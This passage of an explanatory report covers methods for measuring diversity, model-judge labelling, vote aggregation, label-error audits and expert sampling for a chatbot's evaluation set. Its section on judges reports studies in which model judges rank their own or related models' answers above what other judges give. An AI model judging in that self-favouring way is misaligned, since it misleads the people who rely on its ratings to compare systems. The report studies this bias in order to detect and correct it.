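#### Separating resemblance from coverage

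A single similarity score between a new set and a reference set cannot distinguish replies that are unlike anything in the reference from replies that resemble only part of it. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, calculate a separate score for each problem. Let a be the average distance from each new item to the nearest reference item. Let b be the smallest average distance that the new items would have to move to reproduce the reference set, with every part of it filled in the right proportion. With κ as the average distance between two random reference items,

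fidelity = exp(−a ÷ κ)

diversity = exp(−(b − a) ÷ κ)

Suppose half of the reference replies are about billing and half are about medication. The replies within each group are identical and the two groups are a distance of 1 apart, so κ is 0.5. If all the new replies match the billing ones, a is 0 and fidelity is 1. Half of the new replies would have to move a distance of 1, so b is 0.5 and diversity is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

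Wang and colleagues tested the scores on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics. In ten collections of ten topics each, they started with one topic and added the others one by one. The diversity score rose by an average of 0.013 to 0.025 per topic, while fidelity changed little. The scores therefore measure what they should, but diversity falls only slightly when a small topic disappears. In the 20-topic example, with all topics equally far apart, losing the 2% topic would lower diversity only from 1.00 to 0.98.

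Wang and colleagues also used a model to write mathematics problems from between 0.1% and 10% of the seeds in GSM8K. Sets written from more seeds had higher diversity scores, and small models trained on them did better on the real test (a correlation of 0.97 over seven sets). For the reference set, they had the model rewrite every seed once, because a comparison with the human originals would have mixed differences in writing style with differences in the problems. The company could do the same with its original replies if it wants to know what a choice of seeds has left out.

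### Which measures match human judgement

Embedding measures generally match human ratings of diversity better than word-level measures do, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 measures on pairs of sentence sets, checking how often each measure matched GPT-4o's rating of which set was more diverse. Random guessing would match half the time. The table shows four of the measures on three datasets. Self-BLEU is the average overlap in short word sequences between the sentences of a set.

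| Measure | CommonGen (sets by GPT-4-turbo) | ComVE | DimonGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 48.4% | 77.3% | 59.7% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 73.8% | 62.2% |
| Mean embedding similarity | 76.9% | 76.4% | 66.6% |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 79.3% | 76.8% | 67.6% |

The embedding measures did much better on CommonGen, slightly better on DimonGen and no better on ComVE. Much of the difference on CommonGen comes from sets that the researchers deliberately spoiled, for instance by shuffling words. Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o only 27.6% of the time on the spoiled sets and 73.5% of the time on the unspoiled ones.

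GPT-4o's ratings are themselves silver labels. Five trained annotators agreed with them 80.6% of the time, but the comparison covered only 70 pairs, none from the spoiled sets. The annotators agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.45). When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse of two sets, it picked the second in 87% of cases, regardless of order, so they had it score each set from 1 to 5 instead.

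Almost all the measures gave nonsense a higher diversity score than good writing. Distinct-4 rose from 93.0% for ordinary sentences to 99.9% when the words were in random order. The average embedding distance between sentences rose from 0.27 to 0.42 when a model wrote grammatical sentences that made no sense. A batch of broken rewrites could therefore raise the company's diversity score, so it is important to remove invalid replies before calculating it.

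People may be reluctant to call a set of items diverse when the items are poor. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated the diversity of sets of five stories from each of three systems. A diversity score from a trained model matched the raters' ranking of the systems more closely than embedding distance did. One system still did worse with the raters than with the trained score, possibly because its stories were poor.

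*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among diversity scores from a model judge, embeddings and n-grams, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67. The n-gram scores were already close to their maximum for sets the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. N-gram scores are therefore better for detecting heavy repetition than for comparing two fairly varied sets.

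Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody has validated measures of variety in meaning at the scale researchers now use them. They cite a 2021 experiment by Tevet and Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content but still did worse than human raters. Since these studies rated stories and short sentences, the company would need its own check. Its experts could rank 30 small sets of replies by variety, and the company could keep whichever measure best reproduces their ranking.

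### When variety and correct labels conflict

Pushing a model to write more varied items can make them less useful. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, generated labelled software requirements for four classification tasks. They automatically revised the prompt with the sole goal of increasing the embedding distance between items. Repeated phrases became 10–19% less common. They then trained classifiers on the items and tested the classifiers on real requirements. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 32.5 and 1.9 points on two tasks but fell by 4.5 and 7.8 points on the other two.

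The experiment measured how useful the items were for training, so it doesn't show how many labels were wrong. But El-Hajjami and Salinesi cite earlier work in which methods such as a higher temperature increased diversity and made labels less accurate. In their own tests, the simpler change of asking for 20 items in one prompt, instead of one item in each of 20 prompts, had no such trade-off. It made repeated phrases about a quarter less common and raised F1 on all four tasks, by 6 to 43.8 points.

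Some of the requests Greenstein and colleagues generated required several commands, and when they sought unusual values for every command, implausible combinations became too frequent. They therefore sought unusual values for only one command per request and let the model fill in the others to match. They also filtered out unrealistic requests. In a manual check of 100 requests from each dataset, theirs were about as correct as those in two less varied datasets.

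The most unusual rewrites deserve extra checking. A reply can differ greatly from all the others because it covers a rare situation, or because the model changed its meaning while rewriting it. If experts label the 50 most unusual replies and a separate random sample of 50, the company can see whether inherited labels are wrong more often among the unusual ones.

### Whether several models restore variety

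Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that when one model keeps producing similar replies, combining it with others may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, each of which answered every request 50 times. The average similarity among a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began phone-case advertisements with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

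Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and consider the evidence inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that. A stricter baseline is pairs that express different ideas, 20% to 32% of which exceed 0.8. The similarities Jiang and colleagues reported exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. However, an average similarity of 0.71 between two models is no higher than is typical for answers that express different ideas.

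Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, collected 50 answers from each, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as pickpockets and glaciers, but most of the rare ones came from five models that often listed several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Fifteen models from three companies therefore still used the same comparison most often. People might too, as the comparison is ancient, but neither study has human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

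Pooling the models' answers added variety by one embedding measure, the effective rank, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the answers vary. Over 12 topics, it averaged 17.4 within a single model and 43.7 for all 15 models together. Part of this increase must come from sample size, since each model gave 50 answers and the pool held 750. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the averages to 28.9 and 120.2, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

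Using several models varies the wording and may add a few ideas that one model would miss, but it is unlikely to supply a topic that nobody asked for. If the company needs replies about drug interactions, seeds and quotas for that topic are more reliable. Each added model is also another source of label errors, so the company should record which model wrote each reply.

### AILuminate's plan for continuous refreshes

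MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, published a plan in April 2026 that makes diversity checks part of every refresh. The first version of AILuminate has 24,000 prompts, all written by people. MLCommons keeps them private and holds sets in reserve.

The plan cites scores from BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks on the steps their makers have taken against 57 known ways of failing. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 on longevity, which concerns how long a test stays useful, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. A score of zero means no mitigation, and 100 means that all known risks have been addressed. According to the BenchRisk paper, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), every low-scoring benchmark should gain substantially from greater secrecy, but there are too few high-scoring benchmarks to establish whether the longevity score, which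 measures precautions, predicts how long a test lasts. BenchRisk also lists the use of language models to write prompts as a risk to correctness, which would count against most of the refresh methods in this field.

MLCommons proposes three changes that bear on diversity and labels:

- Measured performance, rather than the calendar, will decide when to retire a prompt. Reasons include a prompt that no longer separates safer systems from less safe ones, or results that closely track those of another prompt. The measurements will draw on item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test item and how well it distinguishes between those who take the test.
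- Every time prompts enter or leave the set, MLCommons will recalculate the balance across the 12 hazard categories, the spread of difficulty and the linguistic diversity. Any gap will become a specification for the next prompts.
- A figure called ground truth density will record the share of prompts that qualified people have validated, with separate tracking by hazard category.

Retirement and rebalancing should happen together. A prompt that every current system handles safely no longer helps to rank those systems, but it may be one of the few about a rare hazard. Retiring such prompts without rebalancing could empty a category.

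In April 2026, the private testing, the reserve prompts, the model judges and the agreements with AI providers were in place. People reviewed items only when staff thought it necessary. The three changes were still plans, and so was a process for sending human reviewers the cases that were difficult for the model judges. MLCommons said that it would build the first working parts during 2026 and describe the selection criteria in a later technical paper, which does not appear to have been published by early December. The plan gives no thresholds for retiring a prompt and no target for human validation.

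The chatbot company could start measuring ground truth density immediately, since this requires only a record of which labels an expert has checked. If experts check a random 500 of the 5,000 replies, the density is 10%. Only about ten of the 100 replies on drug interactions would have an expert label, too few to tell whether the judge handles that topic well.

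## Labelling the new items with a model

When experts check one reply in ten, the other nine keep whatever label the judge gives them. The company can make those labels more consistent by running the judge several times and taking the most common label, but this removes only the mistakes that vary from run to run. If the judge misreads a rule in the policy, every run is likely to misread it, and the wrong label will look as certain as a right one.

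### Setting up the judge

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used a procedure that the company could adapt as follows:

1. Give the judge the reply, the customer's question and the current policy, but not the old label.
2. Run it five times, each time allowing "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "cannot tell".
3. Accept a label if at least four of the five runs agree on it.
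4. Send the replies without an accepted label to experts, along with those where the new label contradicts the old one.

Gaps in the written criteria can lead the model and the experts to disagree. UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses GPT-4o to grade search results, has four written grades, from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (devoted to answering it). *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) describes a query about how to dispose of electronic devices. UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but a human assessor called it irrelevant. The grade definitions don't specify whether a battery is an electronic device. The company's policy could have a similar gap if it forbids "medical advice" without stating whether the usual adult dose of a painkiller counts.

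Ye and colleagues hid the old label because a judge that sees it may favour it. People do this too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which assessors who first saw a model's answer tended to conform to it, even when it was clearly wrong.

Letting the judge abstain is useful when an item lacks a fact the label depends on. The reply "Yes, you can take them together" may be safe or dangerous, depending on which medicines the customer named. If the judge can't abstain, it has to guess, and nobody can later tell the guess from a well-founded label. The option needs narrow wording, though, or the judge may use it for every borderline reply. Ye and colleagues allowed "unknown" only when a necessary fact was clearly absent and could not reasonably be inferred. "Unknown" made up 7.4% of their accepted test labels.

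### What a vote removes

A model can label the same items differently on a second run. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 11,865 pairs of biomedical claims to test whether models can tell real contradictions from differences in context. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, supplied the test labels. When the researchers ran it again on 100 pairs with the same prompt template, only 70% of the labels matched (kappa 0.456). At most one of two different labels can be right, so at least 15% of all labels from the two runs were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since no expert has labelled the pairs. A Llama model matched 64% of the released labels (kappa 0.20), but it saw only the claims, not the abstracts they came from.

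A vote works well against this kind of error. If each run independently labels a reply wrongly with probability q, the majority of five runs is wrong with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

This is 0.9% for q = 10% and 99.1% for q = 90%, so voting makes the label more likely to be wrong when the judge is usually wrong about a reply.

Both kinds of reply can occur in the same set. Suppose the company's judge has a 3% chance of error on each of 4,800 replies, but a 90% chance on each of the other 200, which all involve a rule it misreads. A single run gets 6.5% of labels wrong, like the working judge from earlier. The majority of five runs gets 4.0% wrong, and more runs would not lower that.

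Requiring four of five runs to agree hardly helps. About 57 replies would fail and go to experts, including only 16 of the 200 problem replies. Of the 4,943 labels that pass, 184 would be wrong, nearly all on the misread rule. Experts would find these errors only if they also read replies that passed, which is a reason to give them a random sample as well as the disputed cases.

Five runs at a temperature near zero would agree almost automatically, so Ye and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

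#### Several judges instead of several runs

Using different models should help more, because they need not share a misreading. In practice they share many, so a panel's size can be misleading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on about 1,000 items with gold labels and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as k correlated ones is roughly

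effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this gives 2.18. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%) and all were right on 290. If their errors were independent, fewer than one item would be expected to have nine wrong labels. If the judges gave the same wrong label on each of the 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. SynthAVE's expert audit found a lower error rate among its unanimous labels, but those labels had also matched the label from the procedure that generated the item. A panel that reads only the finished text doesn't have that check.

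Changing the input between runs can expose some shared errors. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight judges by having them choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. The preferred answer changed in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random error could not push the figure above 50%, the rate for coin tosses, so the judges must have been following position. Five runs in the same order would have repeated the mistake and produced a confident vote. The chatbot company avoids this problem by labelling replies one at a time, but it could still vary the order in which the prompt lists the labels or the policy rules.

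### The MedCalc-Bench audit

The most thoroughly checked model-labelled test set is MedCalc-Bench, which measures whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. To produce its 11,100 labelled items, GPT-3.5 matched each patient's notes to one of 55 calculators, GPT-4 extracted the facts that the calculator needed, and a Python script computed the score from those facts.

One of the calculators, the LACE score, estimates the risk of readmission to hospital. A patient who stays four days gets 4 points, plus 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for two recent emergency visits, for a total of 11. If GPT-4 had overlooked one of the visits, the stored answer would have been 10. A numerical answer has to be within 5% of the stored one, so a model that correctly answered 11 would be marked wrong.

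Ye and colleagues found three kinds of error in the labels:

- GPT-4 had extracted a wrong fact. In one case it apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value.
- A script had applied the wrong rule. The one for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one of the values twice.
- The question had no valid answer. One asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

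The script errors are the clearest example of mistakes that voting across runs would miss, because a faulty script gives the same wrong answer every time.

#### Two estimates of the error rate

For the first estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each of the 1,047 test labels five times, with access to web search and the facts and rules behind the label. It rejected the label at least four times for 279 items (26.6%). A physician checked seven of these items and agreed with the model on all of them.

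For the second, the same model calculated each score again without access to the old label. This gave an accepted label for 887 items, mostly because four of the five runs agreed, although three could be enough if another came close. The new label differed from the old by more than 5% on 220 items and was "unknown" on another 66. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set.

The two estimates are close, but they come from the same model and could share its errors. Ye and colleagues describe 27.3% as a minimum because the 160 items without an accepted label were probably the hardest. Calling it a minimum assumes that the old label was wrong whenever it differed from the new one, but their physicians did not always find this.

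Three physicians recalculated 50 of the disputed scores, in most cases without seeing either label. The original labels matched the physicians' scores on 10 items (20%), and the new labels matched on 37 (74%). If the original labels were also right on 20% of all 286 disputed items, they would be wrong on about 22% of the test set, not counting any errors among the other items. The new labels are clearly better on these 50 cases, but 13 of them passed the vote and still did not match the physician's score.

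These percentages do not describe the whole set, because the researchers chose the 50 cases for their large disagreements. Only one physician read each case, so nobody knows how often two physicians would have agreed. Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. For example, the multiplier for converting a high dose of methadone to its morphine equivalent was 12 in older US guidance and is 4.7 in current guidance, but some US states still publish the older rule. A patient taking 100 mg of methadone a day is therefore on the equivalent of 1,200 mg or 470 mg of morphine, depending on the rule.

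#### What the faulty labels did to scores and training

In February 2026 the team tested four frontier models on the 887 items with accepted labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised labels.

The original labels left models little room to score higher. They agreed with the recalculated labels on only 601 of the 887 items, so a model that gave the recalculated answer every time would have scored about 68%. The size of the correction is less certain because the revised labels come mostly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a tested model makes the same mistake as Gemini, its answer is scored as correct.

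Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,593 items. They rewarded one for matching the original labels and the other for matching recalculated ones, and kept everything else the same. Both started at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%.

The gap is largest where the label sets disagree most. It was 8.7 points on all 887 items, measured against the recalculated labels, and about one point on three related medical tests. Because the physicians' answers did not come from a model, the 13.5-point gap is good evidence that faulty labels affect training, but only for one small model on cases chosen to show a difference.

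The audit compares two sets of labels for a single version of the benchmark, so it doesn't measure drift. MedCalc-Bench's makers began releasing revised versions in November 2025, with only brief notes on what had changed. An audit that compared each version's labels with the same physicians' answers would show whether the labels were improving.

### The dispute over search engines

Researchers who test search engines have argued about model-made labels more than most researchers, because their field depends on huge numbers of labels. Assessors grade how well each passage answers a query, and a search system scores well if it ranks the passages with the highest grades near the top. The main public tests are part of TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST.

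The case for model labels rests on how similarly they rank the systems. Kendall's tau, the usual measure, is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties,

share of pairs in opposite order = (1 − tau) ÷ 2

Upadhyay and colleagues compared UMBRELA with NIST's assessors on 77 entries from 19 teams. When entries were ranked by the quality of their top 20 results, tau was 0.89, so the model's ranking and the assessors' ranking disagreed on about one pair of entries in 18. On two measures of the top 100 results, tau was 0.93 and 0.94. The model labelled results for all 301 queries, while the assessors labelled results for 27 without its help. Bing has used model labels alongside human ones since late 2022.

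The agreement was much weaker for single queries, with an average tau of 0.55, so the close overall rankings depend on averaging. UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It labelled 32% of passages irrelevant on the 27 queries, compared with their 52%. Leniency towards every system hardly changes their order, but it would distort the chatbot company's figure for unacceptable replies. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which two methods ranked the systems identically, although the correlation between their individual labels was as low as 0.12.

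The human labels had faults too. For a query about cancer rates on the east coast, an assessor gave the highest grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage. UMBRELA had labelled the passage irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed. They had no second assessor for the same queries, so they could not compare the model's disagreements with assessors to disagreements between assessors.

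They also found no clear benefit from having people correct the model's labels, at least for ranking systems. That may be partly because the assessors stayed close to the labels they saw. The average per-query tau between their grades and UMBRELA's was 0.72 when they saw the model's labels and 0.55 when they worked alone, although the two conditions used different queries.

#### A ceiling on performance

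Ian Soboroff of NIST co-authored the UMBRELA study but has argued against model-made labels. In a passage that Dietz and colleagues quote, he warns that such labels handicap a test by "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". A system loses points when it finds a relevant passage that the labelling model wrongly marked as irrelevant. The original MedCalc-Bench labels had this effect on newer models.

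Dietz and colleagues tested a related danger, which arises when a system uses the same model that later grades it. They took the 60 best entries from the same TREC event and re-ordered each one's results by UMBRELA's labels. By human labels, this improved the systems. But when UMBRELA also did the scoring, its ranking of the systems moved away from the human one:

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
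|---|---|---|
| All 77 entries (Upadhyay and colleagues) | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Best 60 entries (Dietz and colleagues) | 0.84 | 8% |
| The same 60, re-ordered by UMBRELA | 0.63 | 18% |
| The top 20 of those | 0.44 | 28% |

Twelve of the re-ordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. This is an extreme case because the systems used the same labels they were later scored with. A real system could only approximate those labels by calling a similar model.

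In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) found problems with how the best systems were ranked, even without such a loop. They used five years of TREC entries and labels from GPT-4. On one common measure for 2020, the correlation with the human ranking fell from 0.85 to 0.70 when mistakes near the top counted for more. Some entries moved by more than 40 places.

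GPT-4's labels also produced many false discoveries. Of the pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, 54% to 94% did under GPT-4's, depending on the year and measure. Much of this was because GPT-4 had labelled more queries, and larger samples make small differences statistically significant. With equal numbers of queries, the range was 36% to 72%. But GPT-4 and the assessors had labelled different queries, so some disagreement would remain even if every label were perfect. Otero and colleagues did not compare two groups of human-labelled queries, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect from this alone.

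The two sides can both be right because they use the labels for different purposes. The evidence supports using model labels to rank many systems roughly, provided those systems do not use the labelling model. It gives much less support for using them to choose between two strong systems or to test a system that contains the labelling model. If the chatbot company builds a filter on the labelling model, a high score may mean only that the filter reproduces that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

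### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also prefer answers from its own model or a related one. Counting how often it does so can mislead, since those answers may be better. Researchers therefore compare how different judges rate the same answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. Their measure is

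rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own model)

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.97 places, although its answers were generally agreed to be the best.

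Hiding the models' names and giving the judges written criteria made little difference to the bias. Revealing the names reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so the judges favoured their own answers even without names. Removing the written criteria left the bias at 1.26 places. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes be right about its own answer when the other seven are wrong.

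The chatbot company needs labels for single replies, where the evidence is less clear. When the same judges gave scores from 0 to 5, four clearly scored their own answers higher than the other judges did, two scored them about the same and two scored them lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the others did, yet ranked them above 94% of competing answers. A judge that gives everyone low scores will seem hard on itself, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether it prefers its own answers.

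#### Related models

Judge models also favour answers from other models in the same family. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open-weight models and never had a model judge its own answers. In paired comparisons, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

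Simply comparing each judge's ratings of its own family's answers with its ratings of the others would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. Most of that difference arose because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the answers held fixed, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in a related model's answer as to those in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the estimated preference shrank by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

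Not every model family shows this preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its relatives than the other judges were. The company would therefore have to measure the effect for its own judge rather than use a correction from another study.

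#### How a constant preference causes drift

A judge's fixed preference for replies from its own model family has little effect on a trend as long as the same model writes the replies each quarter, but it can distort the trend when that model changes. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies from its own family and 8% of those from another, moving the chatbot to the other family raises the reported share of unacceptable replies by 2.7 points, the same effect as the change of judge described earlier.

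The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than those that write the chatbot's replies or rewrite the test items. Valence, a company that offers AI coaching, uses separate models for generating and scoring, after finding that its scores were higher than human assessors would give. Dietz and colleagues suggest a panel that leaves out the vote of any judge related to the system under test. They add that some preference may remain because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

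A panel also has to keep the same members for the company's figures to be comparable from quarter to quarter. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel. If the company leaves out different judges whenever the chatbot changes, it removes one source of drift but adds another, the change in the panel itself. It could measure both by having the old and new panels label the same few hundred replies.

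## Collecting expert labels and using them to correct scores

The company's experts can label about 500 of the 5,000 replies each quarter. The company uses their labels to measure how often the judge is wrong and to replace some of its wrong labels. A random sample is best for measuring the error rate, but a search among suspicious replies finds more errors to fix. The company therefore has to split its experts' time between random and suspicious replies, and weight the two kinds of label correctly when it calculates the error rate.

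### Combining random and targeted labels

In SynthAVE, the set of product descriptions, a targeted search for label errors was far more efficient than a random one. The expert found the original label wrong in 66.8% of the items where the vote of the 21 judges contradicted it, while the audit found errors in only 3% of the items where the vote confirmed it.

The error rate of the whole set depends on errors among the confirmed labels as well as the disputed ones. Scarinci and colleagues counted 946 errors among the disputed items, so 92.6% of the 12,726 original labels would be correct if every confirmed label were right. From the audit, they estimated about 270 more errors among the confirmed labels, which lowered the figure to 90.5%. A plain average over all 1,816 items that an expert checked would have given 47%, which is far too low.

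The remedy is to weight each group by its share of the set:

overall error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the set × error rate among its expert labels)

The company's judge labelled each of the 5,000 replies five times, and for 57 of them no label came up in four or more runs. If the experts read all 57, plus 300 drawn at random from the other 4,943, they would expect to find the judge's most common label wrong for 16 of the 57 and 11 of the 300. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of 27 ÷ 357, or 7.6%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all replies gives 0.0114 × 28.1% + 0.9886 × 3.67% = 3.9%, close to the true 4.0%.

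The company can also give replies different chances of selection, as long as it records each chance and weights each label by the inverse of that chance. A label on a reply with a one in ten chance of selection then counts as ten. Every reply needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody sampled.

Weighting gets harder when earlier labels affect which replies experts check next. Experts might check ten replies about refunds, find three errors and ask for 50 more. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies this kind of procedure. Each item can collect several silver labels before an expert is asked, if one is asked at all. Calling on experts too early wastes their time, but waiting too long lets wrong labels through. Because each choice depends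 on earlier results, the labels are no longer independent draws, and the usual margins of error may not hold. The paper proposes an estimate that combines these gold and silver labels, and proves that under mild conditions it approaches the true value as the data grow. The company can avoid the problem more simply by drawing its random sample at the start and not changing it in response to early results.

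### How many labels are enough

For a random sample of n labels with agreement p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 labels and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Detecting a change takes many more, because both quarters' figures are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs in each quarter

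n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 90% to 87%, n is about 1,770, more than three times what the experts can label in a quarter. With 300 random labels per quarter, the company would detect such a fall only about one time in five. The smallest fall it could detect with 80% power is about 8 points. Changes of two or three points in a chart of quarterly agreement are therefore mostly noise.

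These figures assume independent samples. If only the judge has changed, both judges can label the same replies, and most of the noise cancels out. Suppose the old judge is right and the new one wrong on 4% of all replies, and the reverse is true on 1%. About 430 expert labels are then enough to detect the same three-point fall.

### Turning disputed cases into better instructions

An expert who corrects one disputed label improves the labelling of only one reply in 5,000. But if the judges disagree because the policy is unclear, the expert's reasoning may be more useful than the label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education researchers had spent six months developing a codebook, a written guide to 29 kinds of tutoring move, while labelling 4,032 of the tutors' utterances.

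He and colleagues went back to the first version of the codebook and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 other utterances. They picked 120 on which the models disagreed strongly. Each expert labelled 60 of these and wrote reasons for the labels, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the experts' labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. The researchers tried two other ways of using the experts' time, and scored each codebook by how often the six models' combined labels matched the experts' 4,032 labels.

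| What the experts did | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (first codebook) | none | 53.4% |
| Edited changes that a model proposed | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Revised the codebook themselves | six months | 57.8% |

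Asking experts to approve a model's edits brought almost no improvement. The model had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts favoured, so its edits were guesses. Having experts label disputed cases helped most with the labels that had caused the most disagreement, raising their F1 score from 0.30 to 0.57.

The three hours leave out the six months' experience the two experts already had with the material. The comparison with their own codebook is hard to interpret because they developed it while labelling the test items, which should have helped it, but never updated labels they had settled under earlier rules, which could have hurt it. The study covers one project, and even with the best codebook, more than a third of the labels were wrong.

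If the chatbot company rewrites its judge's instructions in this way, it has a new judge with a new error rate. The company needs a fresh random sample of replies to measure that rate, because the new judge will probably do unusually well on the disputed replies used to revise the instructions.

### Why experts should label first

An expert who sees the judge's label first may accept it whenever it looks defensible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and a label counted if at least three chose it.

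A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list with AI named as the source, or answers already highlighted on the screen. The majority in the control group chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% in the other groups.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4, treating the human labels as correct. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list of tags, although GPT-4's answers were the same. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 against the control group's labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had reviewed its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. The control group found four excerpts in which a speaker had based decisions on data, but people who saw GPT-4's list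 found 19.

Reviewing GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident about the task and failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group. A company that relied on such checks, or on its experts' confidence, would not notice the problem.

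Nobody established which labels were correct, so some suggestions may have helped people notice things they had missed. But the two models' labels matched each other with an F1 score of only 0.62, and people's labels moved towards those of whichever model they saw. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts with a written policy may be harder to sway than crowdworkers with a subjective task.

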